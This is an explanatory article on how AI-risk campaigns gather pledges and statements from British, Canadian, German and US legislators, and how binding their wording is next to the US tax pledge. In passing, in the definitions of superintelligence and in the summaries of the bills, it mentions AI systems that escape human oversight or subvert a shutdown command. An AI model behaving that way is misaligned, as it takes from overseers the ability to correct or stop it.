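# Public pledges by politicians as a lever in AI risk campaigns

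## Pledges, legislators and the demand to stop superintelligence

A political pledge is a politician's public promise to take a stated action, refrain from one, or vote a certain way. Interest groups have collected pledges for decades, on issues such as taxes, university fees and nuclear weapons, because voters can check whether a politician kept a signed promise. Groups that worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same method. Most of what they collect, however, are statements of support, which are weaker than pledges because the politician publicly expresses a view or calls on others to act without promising a vote. A politician who signs either a pledge or a statement of support is a signatory.

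The groups all fear that AI companies will build systems nobody can control, and that the results could include human extinction. They differ over how much to ask for, and the same group may ask for different things in different countries.

### What the campaigns want stopped

Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work, but campaigns define it differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets a higher bar, defining it as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". ControlAI's Canadian statement defines it by danger instead of intelligence, as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international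 stability, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

An American bill mixes the two approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban would cover systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, as well as systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. An AI agent of moderate intelligence that evaded shutdown might therefore be banned, even if it were far less intelligent than humanity as a whole. This means two legislators who both pledge to oppose superintelligence can have different systems in mind.

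The demands fall into three types. The strongest is a ban, which would be permanent under the Sanders–Casar bill. Under the Future of Life Institute's text, it would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The second is a pause in work on more advanced systems, usually until a regulator or treaty is in place, which the Sanders–Casar bill also includes. The mildest is binding rules on the most powerful systems, which would let companies keep building. An example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend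 or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use those means.

### Who collects the signatures

ControlAI is a non-profit that began by approaching members of the British Parliament one at a time and has since expanded into Canada, Germany and the United States. Signatories of its British *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

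The Future of Life Institute, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, works mainly through open letters that anyone can sign. It launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The first signatories listed in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The statement's operative text is a single sentence calling for a conditional prohibition.

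A much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed in March 2026. It repeats the call for a prohibition, with the same two conditions, as one of its 33 principles. Others would require off-switches, deny AI systems legal personhood and impose criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. A coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations drafted the declaration in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. ControlAI and PauseAI both endorsed it. Because the declaration is so broad, an endorser drawn in by the principles on child protection may have no strong view on superintelligence, and readers cannot tell from the list of names which principles each endorser would fight for.

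PauseAI, a grassroots movement with groups in more than fifteen countries, is separate from PauseAI US. In February 2026 PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked members of the European Parliament to support a pause in the development of superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The British branch had earlier won the support of 63 parliamentarians for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that Google had made at an international summit in Seoul. The letter called for a change in company conduct but not for any government action.

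The Political Integrity Project, an American group opposed to money in politics, created the AI Pact, a set of five promises about AI and data centres for election candidates to sign. Signatories promise, among other things, to advocate mandatory safety reviews of AI models and to support a right to sue over harms that models cause. According to WIRED's *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers* (2026), more than fifteen candidates had signed by late August 2026, all but one of them Democrats.

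### A ladder of commitments

Politicians' public commitments on AI fall into five types, from weakest to strongest: a statement of concern, a call on the government to act, endorsement of a named bill, a promise to vote a certain way, and a promise to refuse money. The order reflects how much the politician gives up and how easily outsiders can tell whether the politician kept the commitment.

The Statement on Superintelligence belongs on the bottom rung, as a statement of concern. Although its signers call for a prohibition, the text addresses no government, names no bill and leaves signers with nothing further to do. Its declared aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz defends this approach in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, arguing that common knowledge is worth having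 and that building it need not involve asking for any particular policy.

MPs can also put a concern on record by signing an early day motion, which the House of Commons almost never debates. In a comparison of British campaigns written for the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author describe signing one as "essentially adding your name to a list".

ControlAI's British statement calls on the government to act. Its carefully worded request is for the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation", so an MP of the governing party can sign while asking ministers only to keep their word. The text does not oblige that MP to do anything if ministers fail to do so.

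An endorsement of a named bill is harder to back out of, because opponents can quote the bill's clauses. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and the government answered that it did not support the bill. The refusal matters because few private member's bills, which are introduced by legislators who are not ministers, become law without government help. Sobel introduced his under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech to make the case for a new law.

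American legislators can endorse a bill more formally by becoming cosponsors, which adds their names to a colleague's bill in the official record. Doing so can provoke political opposition. Alex Bores, a Democrat who ran for Congress in New York, cosponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported that groups friendly to the AI industry then targeted his campaign because of it.

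A promise to vote a certain way goes further still, because the official record will show whether it was kept. The clearest AI example concerns state regulation rather than superintelligence. In a November 2025 document from his office, Senator Ed Markey urged fellow Democrats to commit to opposing the annual defence bill if it contained a moratorium on AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI, not companies from developing it. The commitment Markey sought specified the bill, the condition and how to vote, so anyone could have checked it against the roll call. The AI Pact is looser, because a candidate who promises to "support policies" of some kind can still vote against a particular bill and say it was the wrong policy.

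A promise to vote a certain way can also conflict with the whip, which is a party's instruction to its legislators on how to vote, and also the name for the official who enforces it. An MP who has promised to vote for a ban may one day face a whip to vote against it, and will then have to disappoint either the campaigners or the party. As an example of MPs rebelling, lgonza and the co-author cite the 81 Conservatives who defied the whip in October 2011 to vote for a referendum on membership of the European Union.

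A promise to refuse money is at the top of the ladder. In the United States, that money comes mostly from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, their executives and investors had put more than $180 million into such committees and into groups that do not disclose their donors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The best-known committee is Leading the Future, which supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to pledge to reject the committee, a request backed by more than 50 grassroots organisations. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reported in October that Casar, who leads the House Progressive Caucus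 and co-wrote the superintelligence bill, had made a similar appeal to all Democrats.

Super PACs cannot donate directly to candidates, so a candidate may have no money to return. The campaign's petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, therefore asks politicians to publicly condemn Leading the Future as well as reject its funding. The pledge also covers only one committee, and the other side spends money too. Public First PAC, whose affiliate spent heavily to support Bores, drew much of its second-quarter income from executives and employees of the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

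Refusing money ranks first because it can put the signer at a disadvantage in the next election, whether or not Congress ever votes on AI. It is also the commitment least connected to superintelligence, since a legislator could keep it and still oppose every bill the campaigners want.

### How a signature is supposed to become a law

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is the fullest account of how signatures lead to law. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI itself proposes four: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence; a ban on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking; a requirement that companies show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities; and licences for advanced AI development. The second step is to inform every relevant person in the democratic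 process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a public stance on those policies.

ControlAI designed the plan so that anyone in any country may carry it out without the group's permission. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* faults rival plans for working "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

The sequence for a single legislator is a first approach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and then some action in parliament. A country moves from awareness to a coalition of legislators and then to national law. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, argues that governments will not make the real sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence unless they understand the danger about as well as they understand nuclear war. In this argument, if enough countries understood it that well, they could ban development at home and then make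 international agreements like those on nuclear non-proliferation, backed by inspections and sanctions. On this account, a signature is an early result that matters because of the later steps it makes possible.

The step from coalition to law is the least worked out. A government with a majority in the Commons can ignore a large cross-party list of backbenchers and peers, and it controls most of the time the House spends on bills. The signatories must either persuade ministers or have enough members willing to defy the whip to change the results of votes. lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they rate ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians very highly. But even they write that "much remains to be seen" about whether this support will turn into enacted policy.

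### The charge of cheap talk

Sceptics argue that a signature is cheap talk, the game theory term for a message that requires no sacrifice to send and does not bind the sender. Suppose one MP would vote for a ban against the party whip and another never would. If signing is effortless and earns both a little goodwill, both will sign, and campaigners cannot tell from the list which one would defy the whip. If only the first MP signs, the list is accurate but has changed nothing, because that MP already meant to vote for the ban. Social scientists call this a selection effect. It is awkward for campaigners because a long list of sincere supporters looks the same whether the campaign persuaded them or merely found them.

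ControlAI has a partial reply to the point about selection. Miotti reports that legislators who had never heard of the risk often leave a briefing as supporters, and that about half of those briefed in the UK go on to sign. If so, the briefings change what some legislators say in public. It doesn't follow that they change what legislators would do under pressure, and those who sign after an hour's conversation may be the ones who find it hardest to say no.

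A better reply is that a pledge can be useful even if signing it requires no sacrifice, because it can help people who already want to act together. A legislator who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric. A public list that includes former ministers and party colleagues removes some of that fear, and nobody on it had much reason to lie. Sobel signed ControlAI's statement and later introduced a bill, as the plan predicts, though he may have been likely to do so anyway. The argument weakens as the stakes rise. Having colleagues on the list is enough to get a legislator to speak, but may not be enough to get one to vote against the party or face a hostile super PAC at the next election.

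Even sincere signatories may not want a ban on superintelligence. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, is one of the most prominent supporters of ControlAI's British campaign. When Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, asked her about the campaign, she described success as three things a government could do without banning anything: serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, and "guardrails put in place".

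## How campaigns collect signatures from legislators

Berger is one of 125 British legislators who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to lgonza and the co-author, about three full-time staff did the recruiting. They started with no contacts in Parliament and held more than 160 meetings.

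### From a cold email to a signature

Campaigns start by writing to legislators without an introduction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes looking first for parliamentarians interested in AI. That was slow, so García Martínez began writing to others too, and more of them agreed to meet than expected. García Martínez wrote again to those who did not reply, and tried to ask at the end of meetings whether a colleague might also be interested.

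Legislators have a practical reason to accept, because few of their offices have anyone with time to research AI. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom work mostly on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly through occasional use of chatbots.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They first show the legislator a 2023 statement and its list of signatories, in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. They start with this rather than their own claim that AI could cause extinction because a legislator has no reason to take a stranger's word for it. They also bring press articles and polling, including a YouGov survey, run with ControlAI,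 in which 87% of respondents supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

After the briefing, the campaigner asks the legislator to sign. García Martínez treats the answer as a test of whether the briefing worked, since parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in its text, although staffers and MPs had warned early on that nobody would sign a text containing it. By May 2025, about one in three of the legislators ControlAI had met had signed.

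The rate has since risen to about 48.5%, according to lgonza and the co-author, whose figures exclude anyone who signed without a meeting or before it began. If the rate holds across all 160 or so meetings, briefings produced about 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so legislators, over a third of the list, signed by email or had decided before the briefing started, so what ControlAI's staff said in briefings may have had little influence on them.

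Many of those 45 probably signed after seeing colleagues do so. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find because signing early was risky. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing ControlAI to other members, and MPs found it easier to sign once they saw trusted colleagues on the list.

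The campaign was already gaining signatures more slowly by early 2026, when García Martínez described its message as spreading "faster and faster". In *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, Hersey (2025) reported that the total had passed 100 by 9 December 2025, or about eight signatures a month over the first year. From then until May 2026, the campaign added about five a month. In August 2026, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the total as "over 125". ControlAI may have moved its effort to other countries and to getting more out of existing supporters, or it may have been running out of legislators willing to sign.

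Once legislators sign, ControlAI publishes their names on its website and encourages them to speak out. lgonza and a co-author count 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, compared with 125 signatures.

The last step is to ask the legislator to act in parliament, for example by speaking in a debate or backing an amendment. García Martínez began raising these options earlier in meetings after one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The most ambitious option is to introduce a bill. ControlAI had one drafted with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to the prime minister's office and invited MPs and peers to take it up. Sobel's bill is ControlAI's work, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

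ControlAI argues more directly for a ban as legislators come to understand the issue, so the figure of 125 reflects support only for the statement's milder request.

### Who signs

In May 2026, ControlAI's public list had 120 names: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. Twenty-five of the MPs were Labour, about 6% of those elected for the party in 2024. MPs from some smaller parties signed at far higher rates. All four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected that year were on the list, as were five of the nine from the Scottish National Party. Only three of the 121 Conservative MPs and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats were on it, and none from Reform UK. The remaining two MPs came from Northern Ireland's Alliance Party and Social Democratic and Labour Party.

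The campaign is therefore cross-party, but its support in the Commons comes mostly from Labour and from parties too small to form a government. Conservatives are more common among the peers who signed. One is Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Other former ministers who signed include Lord Browne, a Labour former defence secretary, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and Sir John Whittingdale. Former ministers give the list authority, and they can speak more freely than serving ministers, who must defend government policy.

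ControlAI mainly targets backbench MPs and peers. Some of the Labour backbenchers on the list had already defied their leaders. John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman were all temporarily suspended from Labour's parliamentary party after 2024 for rebelling. Such MPs could be useful if the campaign one day needs rebels, but because they were already willing to rebel, they are weak evidence that signing makes anyone more independent.

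MPs matter most to the fate of a bill, but they seem somewhat harder to recruit than peers and members of the devolved legislatures. MPs received 42% of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave up to February 2026, but made up 37% of the names on the list in May. The gap is small, though, and some people on the list never had a briefing. Peers never face an election, and members of the devolved legislatures can't vote on a bill at Westminster, so both groups risk less by signing.

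Lists of signatories also go out of date as legislators leave office. The public list included 25 members of the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, both of which were up for election on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125. ControlAI's August total does not separate sitting legislators from former ones.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether ControlAI's 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared it with eight British campaigns. They chose campaigns that varied in method, size and political setting, and describe all eight as well known and relatively successful. For each campaign they recorded how many people signed, how long it took, how many staff worked on it and what advantages it had at the start, such as founders with friends in Parliament or a celebrity supporter.

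The authors declare their ties to ControlAI. Some of its staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, the authors' volunteer group. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and could comment on a draft. The study recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

| Campaign and starting year | Names collected | Time taken | Staff on parliamentary work | What a name meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
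| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Support for a statement on AI risk and regulation |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Support for the Climate and Nature Bill |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 80 now, over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Membership of a caucus with broad principles |
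| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Signing letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | An online pledge on Palestinian rights |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | A pledge by a member of the public |
| Results UK (1986) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Membership of cross-party groups |
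| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signing an early day motion |

ControlAI collected 7.8 signatures a month, the People's Pledge 7.3 and Zero Hour 3.7. On this basis, lgonza and the co-author place ControlAI among the fastest campaigns they studied. But the People's Pledge counted only MPs, and it signed them up more than twice as fast as ControlAI, which recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly three a month. The figure of 7.8 is also calculated from December 2024, whereas García Martínez dates ControlAI's first briefings and requests to sign to September. Counting from then lowers its overall rate to about six a month.

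The ranking by signatures per staff member is even less certain. ControlAI, with three people on parliamentary work, gained about 31 signatures per staff member per year. The People's Pledge gained between 17 and 29. Zero Hour gained about 22 if it had two such staff and about 45 if it had one, so it could rank below ControlAI or well above it. If everyone who worked on each campaign is counted, ControlAI is again ahead of Zero Hour, with 6 to 10 signatures per person per year compared with about 3. Most of Zero Hour's 15 or so people were volunteers.

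Better staffing records would not settle the matter, because a signature did not mean the same thing in each campaign. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. But their example of a high-commitment request is publicly backing specific legislation, which Zero Hour's supporters did, while ControlAI's statement names no bill. The rating for the Big Ask is also inconsistent, since the study's table lists its request as "moderate-high" but the text describes signing an early day motion as a low-commitment act. The Big Ask helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008, so ease of signing is a poor guide to what a campaign will achieve.

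The authors also count the novelty of ControlAI's subject as a handicap. It clearly was in one respect, since before the campaign began, the only sitting legislator they could find anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI was Ted Lieu, the American congressman who later co-wrote the kill switch bill. But novelty can also help. When parties have no settled position, an MP can sign without contradicting the leadership, and few constituents will be angry. Zero Hour's supporters, by contrast, were taking a side in an old argument about climate policy.

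Comparing rates also favours younger campaigns. ControlAI's rate covers its first 16 months, when it could approach the most receptive legislators, while Zero Hour's is an average over five and a half years that included a general election. Elections can sharply reduce a campaign's support. The Conservative Environment Network went from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election, and ControlAI's Westminster supporters have not yet faced one.

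The recruitment is still impressive, but these limitations mean the study cannot support its claim that briefings are more efficient than the other methods.

### Whom the industry meets

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, it had far less contact with ministers than the AI industry did. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies in the British government's published records from October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

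The records leave out meetings with MPs, who do not have to disclose them. Some of the MPs and staffers García Martínez met said that technology firms often lobbied them as well. A meeting also does not prove influence, because hearing from companies is part of a minister's job. Still, the figures show a weakness in collecting signatures from backbenchers, since the companies have far more chances to speak to the ministers whose support a bill usually needs.

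### Emails, questionnaires and letters

Private briefings are slow, so campaigns also ask constituents to write to their representatives. By May 2026, ControlAI's British subscribers had used its online tool to send more than 10,000 of these emails. lgonza and a co-author estimate that the emails alone produced between 5 and 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 messages. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings.

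The direct count probably understates the emails' effect. An MP who has received several emails is more likely to accept a meeting, and García Martínez credits the emails with making the subject more prominent in Parliament. Zero Hour relies mainly on pressure from constituents and has more than 75,000 registered supporters. Its campaign shows that this method can recruit many MPs, given enough people and several years.

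In the United States, some groups approach politicians before they win office. In 2026, Public First Action, an Anthropic-backed advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, sent a questionnaire to candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the questionnaire covers transparency, child protection, jobs, national security, whistleblower protection and how to divide responsibility between federal and state governments. Axios does not list superintelligence among the topics.

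A questionnaire can reveal more than a signature does, because a candidate may be firm on one topic and evasive on another. It also reaches candidates when they want support. Public First Action has ties to three political committees, one for each party and one for both, and candidates know that such committees spend money on races. This gives them a reason to reply, but also to give whatever answers the group wants.

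A one-off letter is sent to a particular person at a particular time, and the recipient has to answer or be seen to ignore it. ControlAI's statement, by contrast, stays open for years to gather names. In 2025, PauseAI UK used a letter to confront Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Its 63 supporters objected that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. They were holding a company to its own promise, which is easier to ask of a legislator than support for a new law. The supporters included Lord Browne and the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, who both also signed ControlAI's statement, so adding the two totals would count some people twice.

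The September 2026 letter supported Sobel's ban, a much stronger demand than the regulation sought in ControlAI's statement. It had more than 70 signatories by Stan's count, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's statement by May. The two groups may include different people, but the counts suggest that support at Westminster did not collapse when the request changed from regulation to prohibition.

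### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with even fewer staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and by August 2026 more than 30 had backed the campaign. That is up to three in ten, close to the rate in Britain's first months, although the Canadian campaign asks for a prohibition from the start. The meetings also contributed to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

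Germany is at an earlier stage. ControlAI had one employee there too. Miotti reported in March 2026 that the number of lawmakers briefed across Canada and Germany had grown from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. ControlAI's German statement lists Matthias David Mieves, a member of the Bundestag, as a supporter. One version of the statement called on Canada to negotiate the treaty, apparently because someone had copied the text from the Canadian campaign.

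ControlAI has held many meetings in the United States, but they have not produced a comparable list. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and people working in more than 90 congressional offices. Most of those offices sent staff, who can pass on a warning but cannot sign for the member. ControlAI has also helped Americans send their elected officials more than 195,000 messages, many times the British number, asking them to support legislation banning the development of superintelligence. The group publishes totals of supporters for Britain and Canada but not for the United States.

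## What the wording commits a signer to

The signers on ControlAI's British and Canadian lists signed different texts, and neither text contains a promise to vote for anything. A reader can judge how much a text obliges its signers to do by asking who has to act, what they have to do, by when, and whether an outsider could tell from one recorded vote that a signer had broken the pledge. The last question matters most to campaigners, because a recorded vote is often the only hard evidence of what a legislator did.

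### ControlAI's British and Canadian statements

The British statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. An MP could sign this part while privately doubting them, because it only reports what they said. lgonza and the co-author describe the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk", which is more than signing it requires. Signatories take their own position in the next paragraph, where they agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement does not define "superintelligent".

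In the last part of the text, signatories agree that the UK can secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so ministers are the ones who have to act. The text contains no deadline or description of what the regulation should require. Signing it also doesn't oblige anyone to accept ControlAI's separate invitation to champion its draft bill.

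The Canadian statement proposes a bolder remedy. Its signatories agree that protecting Canadians from superintelligence must be a national security priority, and that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development. Again the government has to act, since ministers rather than backbenchers negotiate and ratify treaties in Canada. The statement has no deadline either, which is odd given how urgent ControlAI thinks the problem is. A ControlAI co-founder told a parliamentary committee that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or sooner, according to evidence published by the House of Commons of Canada.

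Unlike the others on the Canadian list, Martin Champoux signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party that won 22 seats in the 2025 election. The campaign began with more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, but the tracker's entry on the statement names only 15 signatories besides Champoux. More than half the supporters may therefore have joined through his signature. An individual Bloc MP could more easily disown the statement later because they never personally signed it. However, a party that has taken a collective position may whip its members to vote for it, which no British signatory can count on.

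### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is a set of promises about what signers themselves will do, unlike ControlAI's statements. Its organiser, the Political Integrity Project, already grades candidates on financial transparency, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Daniel Lobo-Lewis, a co-founder of the project, told WIRED that the founders arrived at the pact's five promises by talking to AI safety groups and political organisations working on AI legislation. A progressive political action committee pays for it.

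WIRED describes four of the promises. Signers pledge to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models, support policies that create an "AI dividend" for workers, and ensure that consumers and companies can sue over harms that models cause. They also pledge to support policies to ban tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centres.

The pact's verbs are weak, since a candidate can advocate safety reviews by giving one speech. "Ensure" is stronger, but no single legislator can ensure that a law passes. "Mandatory" is the strongest word, because the White House was developing a voluntary safety review when the pact appeared, and a signer who settled for a voluntary review would have fallen short of the pledge.

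The wording is vague partly because the signers were running for different offices. They included Dan Osborn, an independent running for the US Senate in Nebraska; Will Lawrence, who had won a Democratic primary in Michigan; and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas. A governor signs or vetoes bills but does not vote on them, so a promise to vote a certain way would not have applied to Hinojosa.

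### The tax pledge

The best-known American pledge is much shorter. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group led by Grover Norquist, launched the Taxpayer Protection Pledge in 1986, and the federal version has two clauses. In the rates clause, according to SourceWatch's *Taxpayer Protection Pledge*, signers promise their constituents and the American people that they will "oppose any and all efforts to increase the marginal income tax rates" on individuals or businesses. In the deductions clause, they promise to oppose any net reduction in tax deductions and credits unless the same amount goes into lowering tax rates.

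Without the deductions clause, a legislator could leave tax rates alone and raise the same money by abolishing a deduction, such as the one for mortgage interest.

Americans for Tax Reform's *About the Pledge* treats the promise as binding for as long as the signer holds the office for which they signed it. The promise needs no deadline because it applies each time a tax bill comes to a vote.

| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | By when | Could one recorded vote show a breach? |
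|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's British statement | The British government | Introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI | No date | Hardly ever, since signers can object to any particular measure |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement | The Canadian government, with other governments | Negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence | No date | Only a vote on whether to negotiate one |
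| AI Pact | The signer, if elected | Advocate safety reviews, support policies on workers and data centres, ensure a right to sue | No date | Rarely, since signers can say they prefer a different bill |
| Tax pledge, rates clause | The signer | Oppose every increase in income tax rates | At every vote while in that office | Yes |
| Tax pledge, deductions clause | The signer | Oppose any net loss of deductions and credits without a matching cut in rates | At every vote while in that office | Yes, once someone has worked out the bill's net effect |

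### Two votes compared

Suppose an MP who signed ControlAI's British statement votes against giving ministers emergency powers to shut down AI systems. A similar vote could arise over an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, which Alex Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs put forward in March 2026 and the Commons had yet to consider in early May. Sobel wrote the amendment with ControlAI's input, and its 11 cosponsors included two other signatories, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne.

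lgonza and the co-author explain that the amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency would mean a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, and the report would have to consider the development of superintelligent AI as a threat to national security.

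An MP who voted against all this would not have broken the statement. The MP could say that rules for AI belong in a dedicated AI bill, or that no minister should be able to switch off data centres that hospitals and banks may depend on. An emergency power also differs from the kind of regulation the signatories called for, which would give developers rules to follow every day. The MP might really be obeying the whip, but any of these explanations would be consistent with the signature.

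Opposing the requirement for a report would come closest to contradicting the pledge, because signatories have already agreed that superintelligent AI would compromise national security. But MPs vote on an amendment as a whole, so the record would not show whether an MP who voted no objected to the report or to the shutdown powers.

Suppose a member of Congress who signed the tax pledge votes for a bill raising the top income tax rate from 37% to 40%. The member has broken the rates clause, which has no exceptions, even if the money would pay for something popular or the same bill cuts other taxes. Anyone with the bill and the list of votes can confirm this in a few minutes.

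The answer would be less clear if the bill raised the tax on petrol instead. Neither clause covers petrol taxes, yet Americans for Tax Reform describes signers as having promised to oppose "any and all tax increases". Politicians also describe the pledge broadly. The Romney Campaign's *Governor Mitt Romney Signs "Taxpayer Protection Pledge"* (2007) presented signing as a commitment to oppose any effort to raise taxes, and quoted the deductions clause without its exception. A signer who voted for the petrol tax could defend the vote by citing the text, but would have trouble explaining it to voters who had heard only the broad description.

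The version for state politicians avoids this problem. According to Americans for Tax Reform, signers promise "to oppose [and vote against/veto] any efforts to increase taxes". This covers every tax. It also specifies what a legislator and a governor must each do, which the AI Pact leaves unresolved.

The deductions clause also needs interpretation. Its literal wording allows only a cut in tax rates to make up for a lost deduction, but Americans for Tax Reform, which wrote the clause, also lets signers make up the loss by expanding another deduction or credit in the same bill. It cites as acceptable a bill by Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, that would have ended targeted energy tax credits and used the revenue to reduce other taxes. With such guidance, signers can know in advance which votes the group will treat as violations. ControlAI's page for the British statement has no such guidance,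 so a signatory and a campaigner could sincerely disagree about whether a given vote broke the commitment.

Even the tax pledge doesn't cover every tax increase. If Congress lets a temporary tax cut expire, taxes go up without anyone voting to raise them.

### Why promises about AI are hard to test

The tax pledge is easy to check partly because signers promise to oppose something. They can keep the promise by voting no, and every bill that would raise income tax rates gives them a chance to break it. Most AI campaigns, by contrast, want a law that does not yet exist. Signers cannot vote for it until someone writes a bill and finds time to debate it, and if that never happens, nobody can tell which signers were committed. The AI request most like the tax pledge came from Senator Markey, who in 2025 also asked fellow Democrats to vote no.

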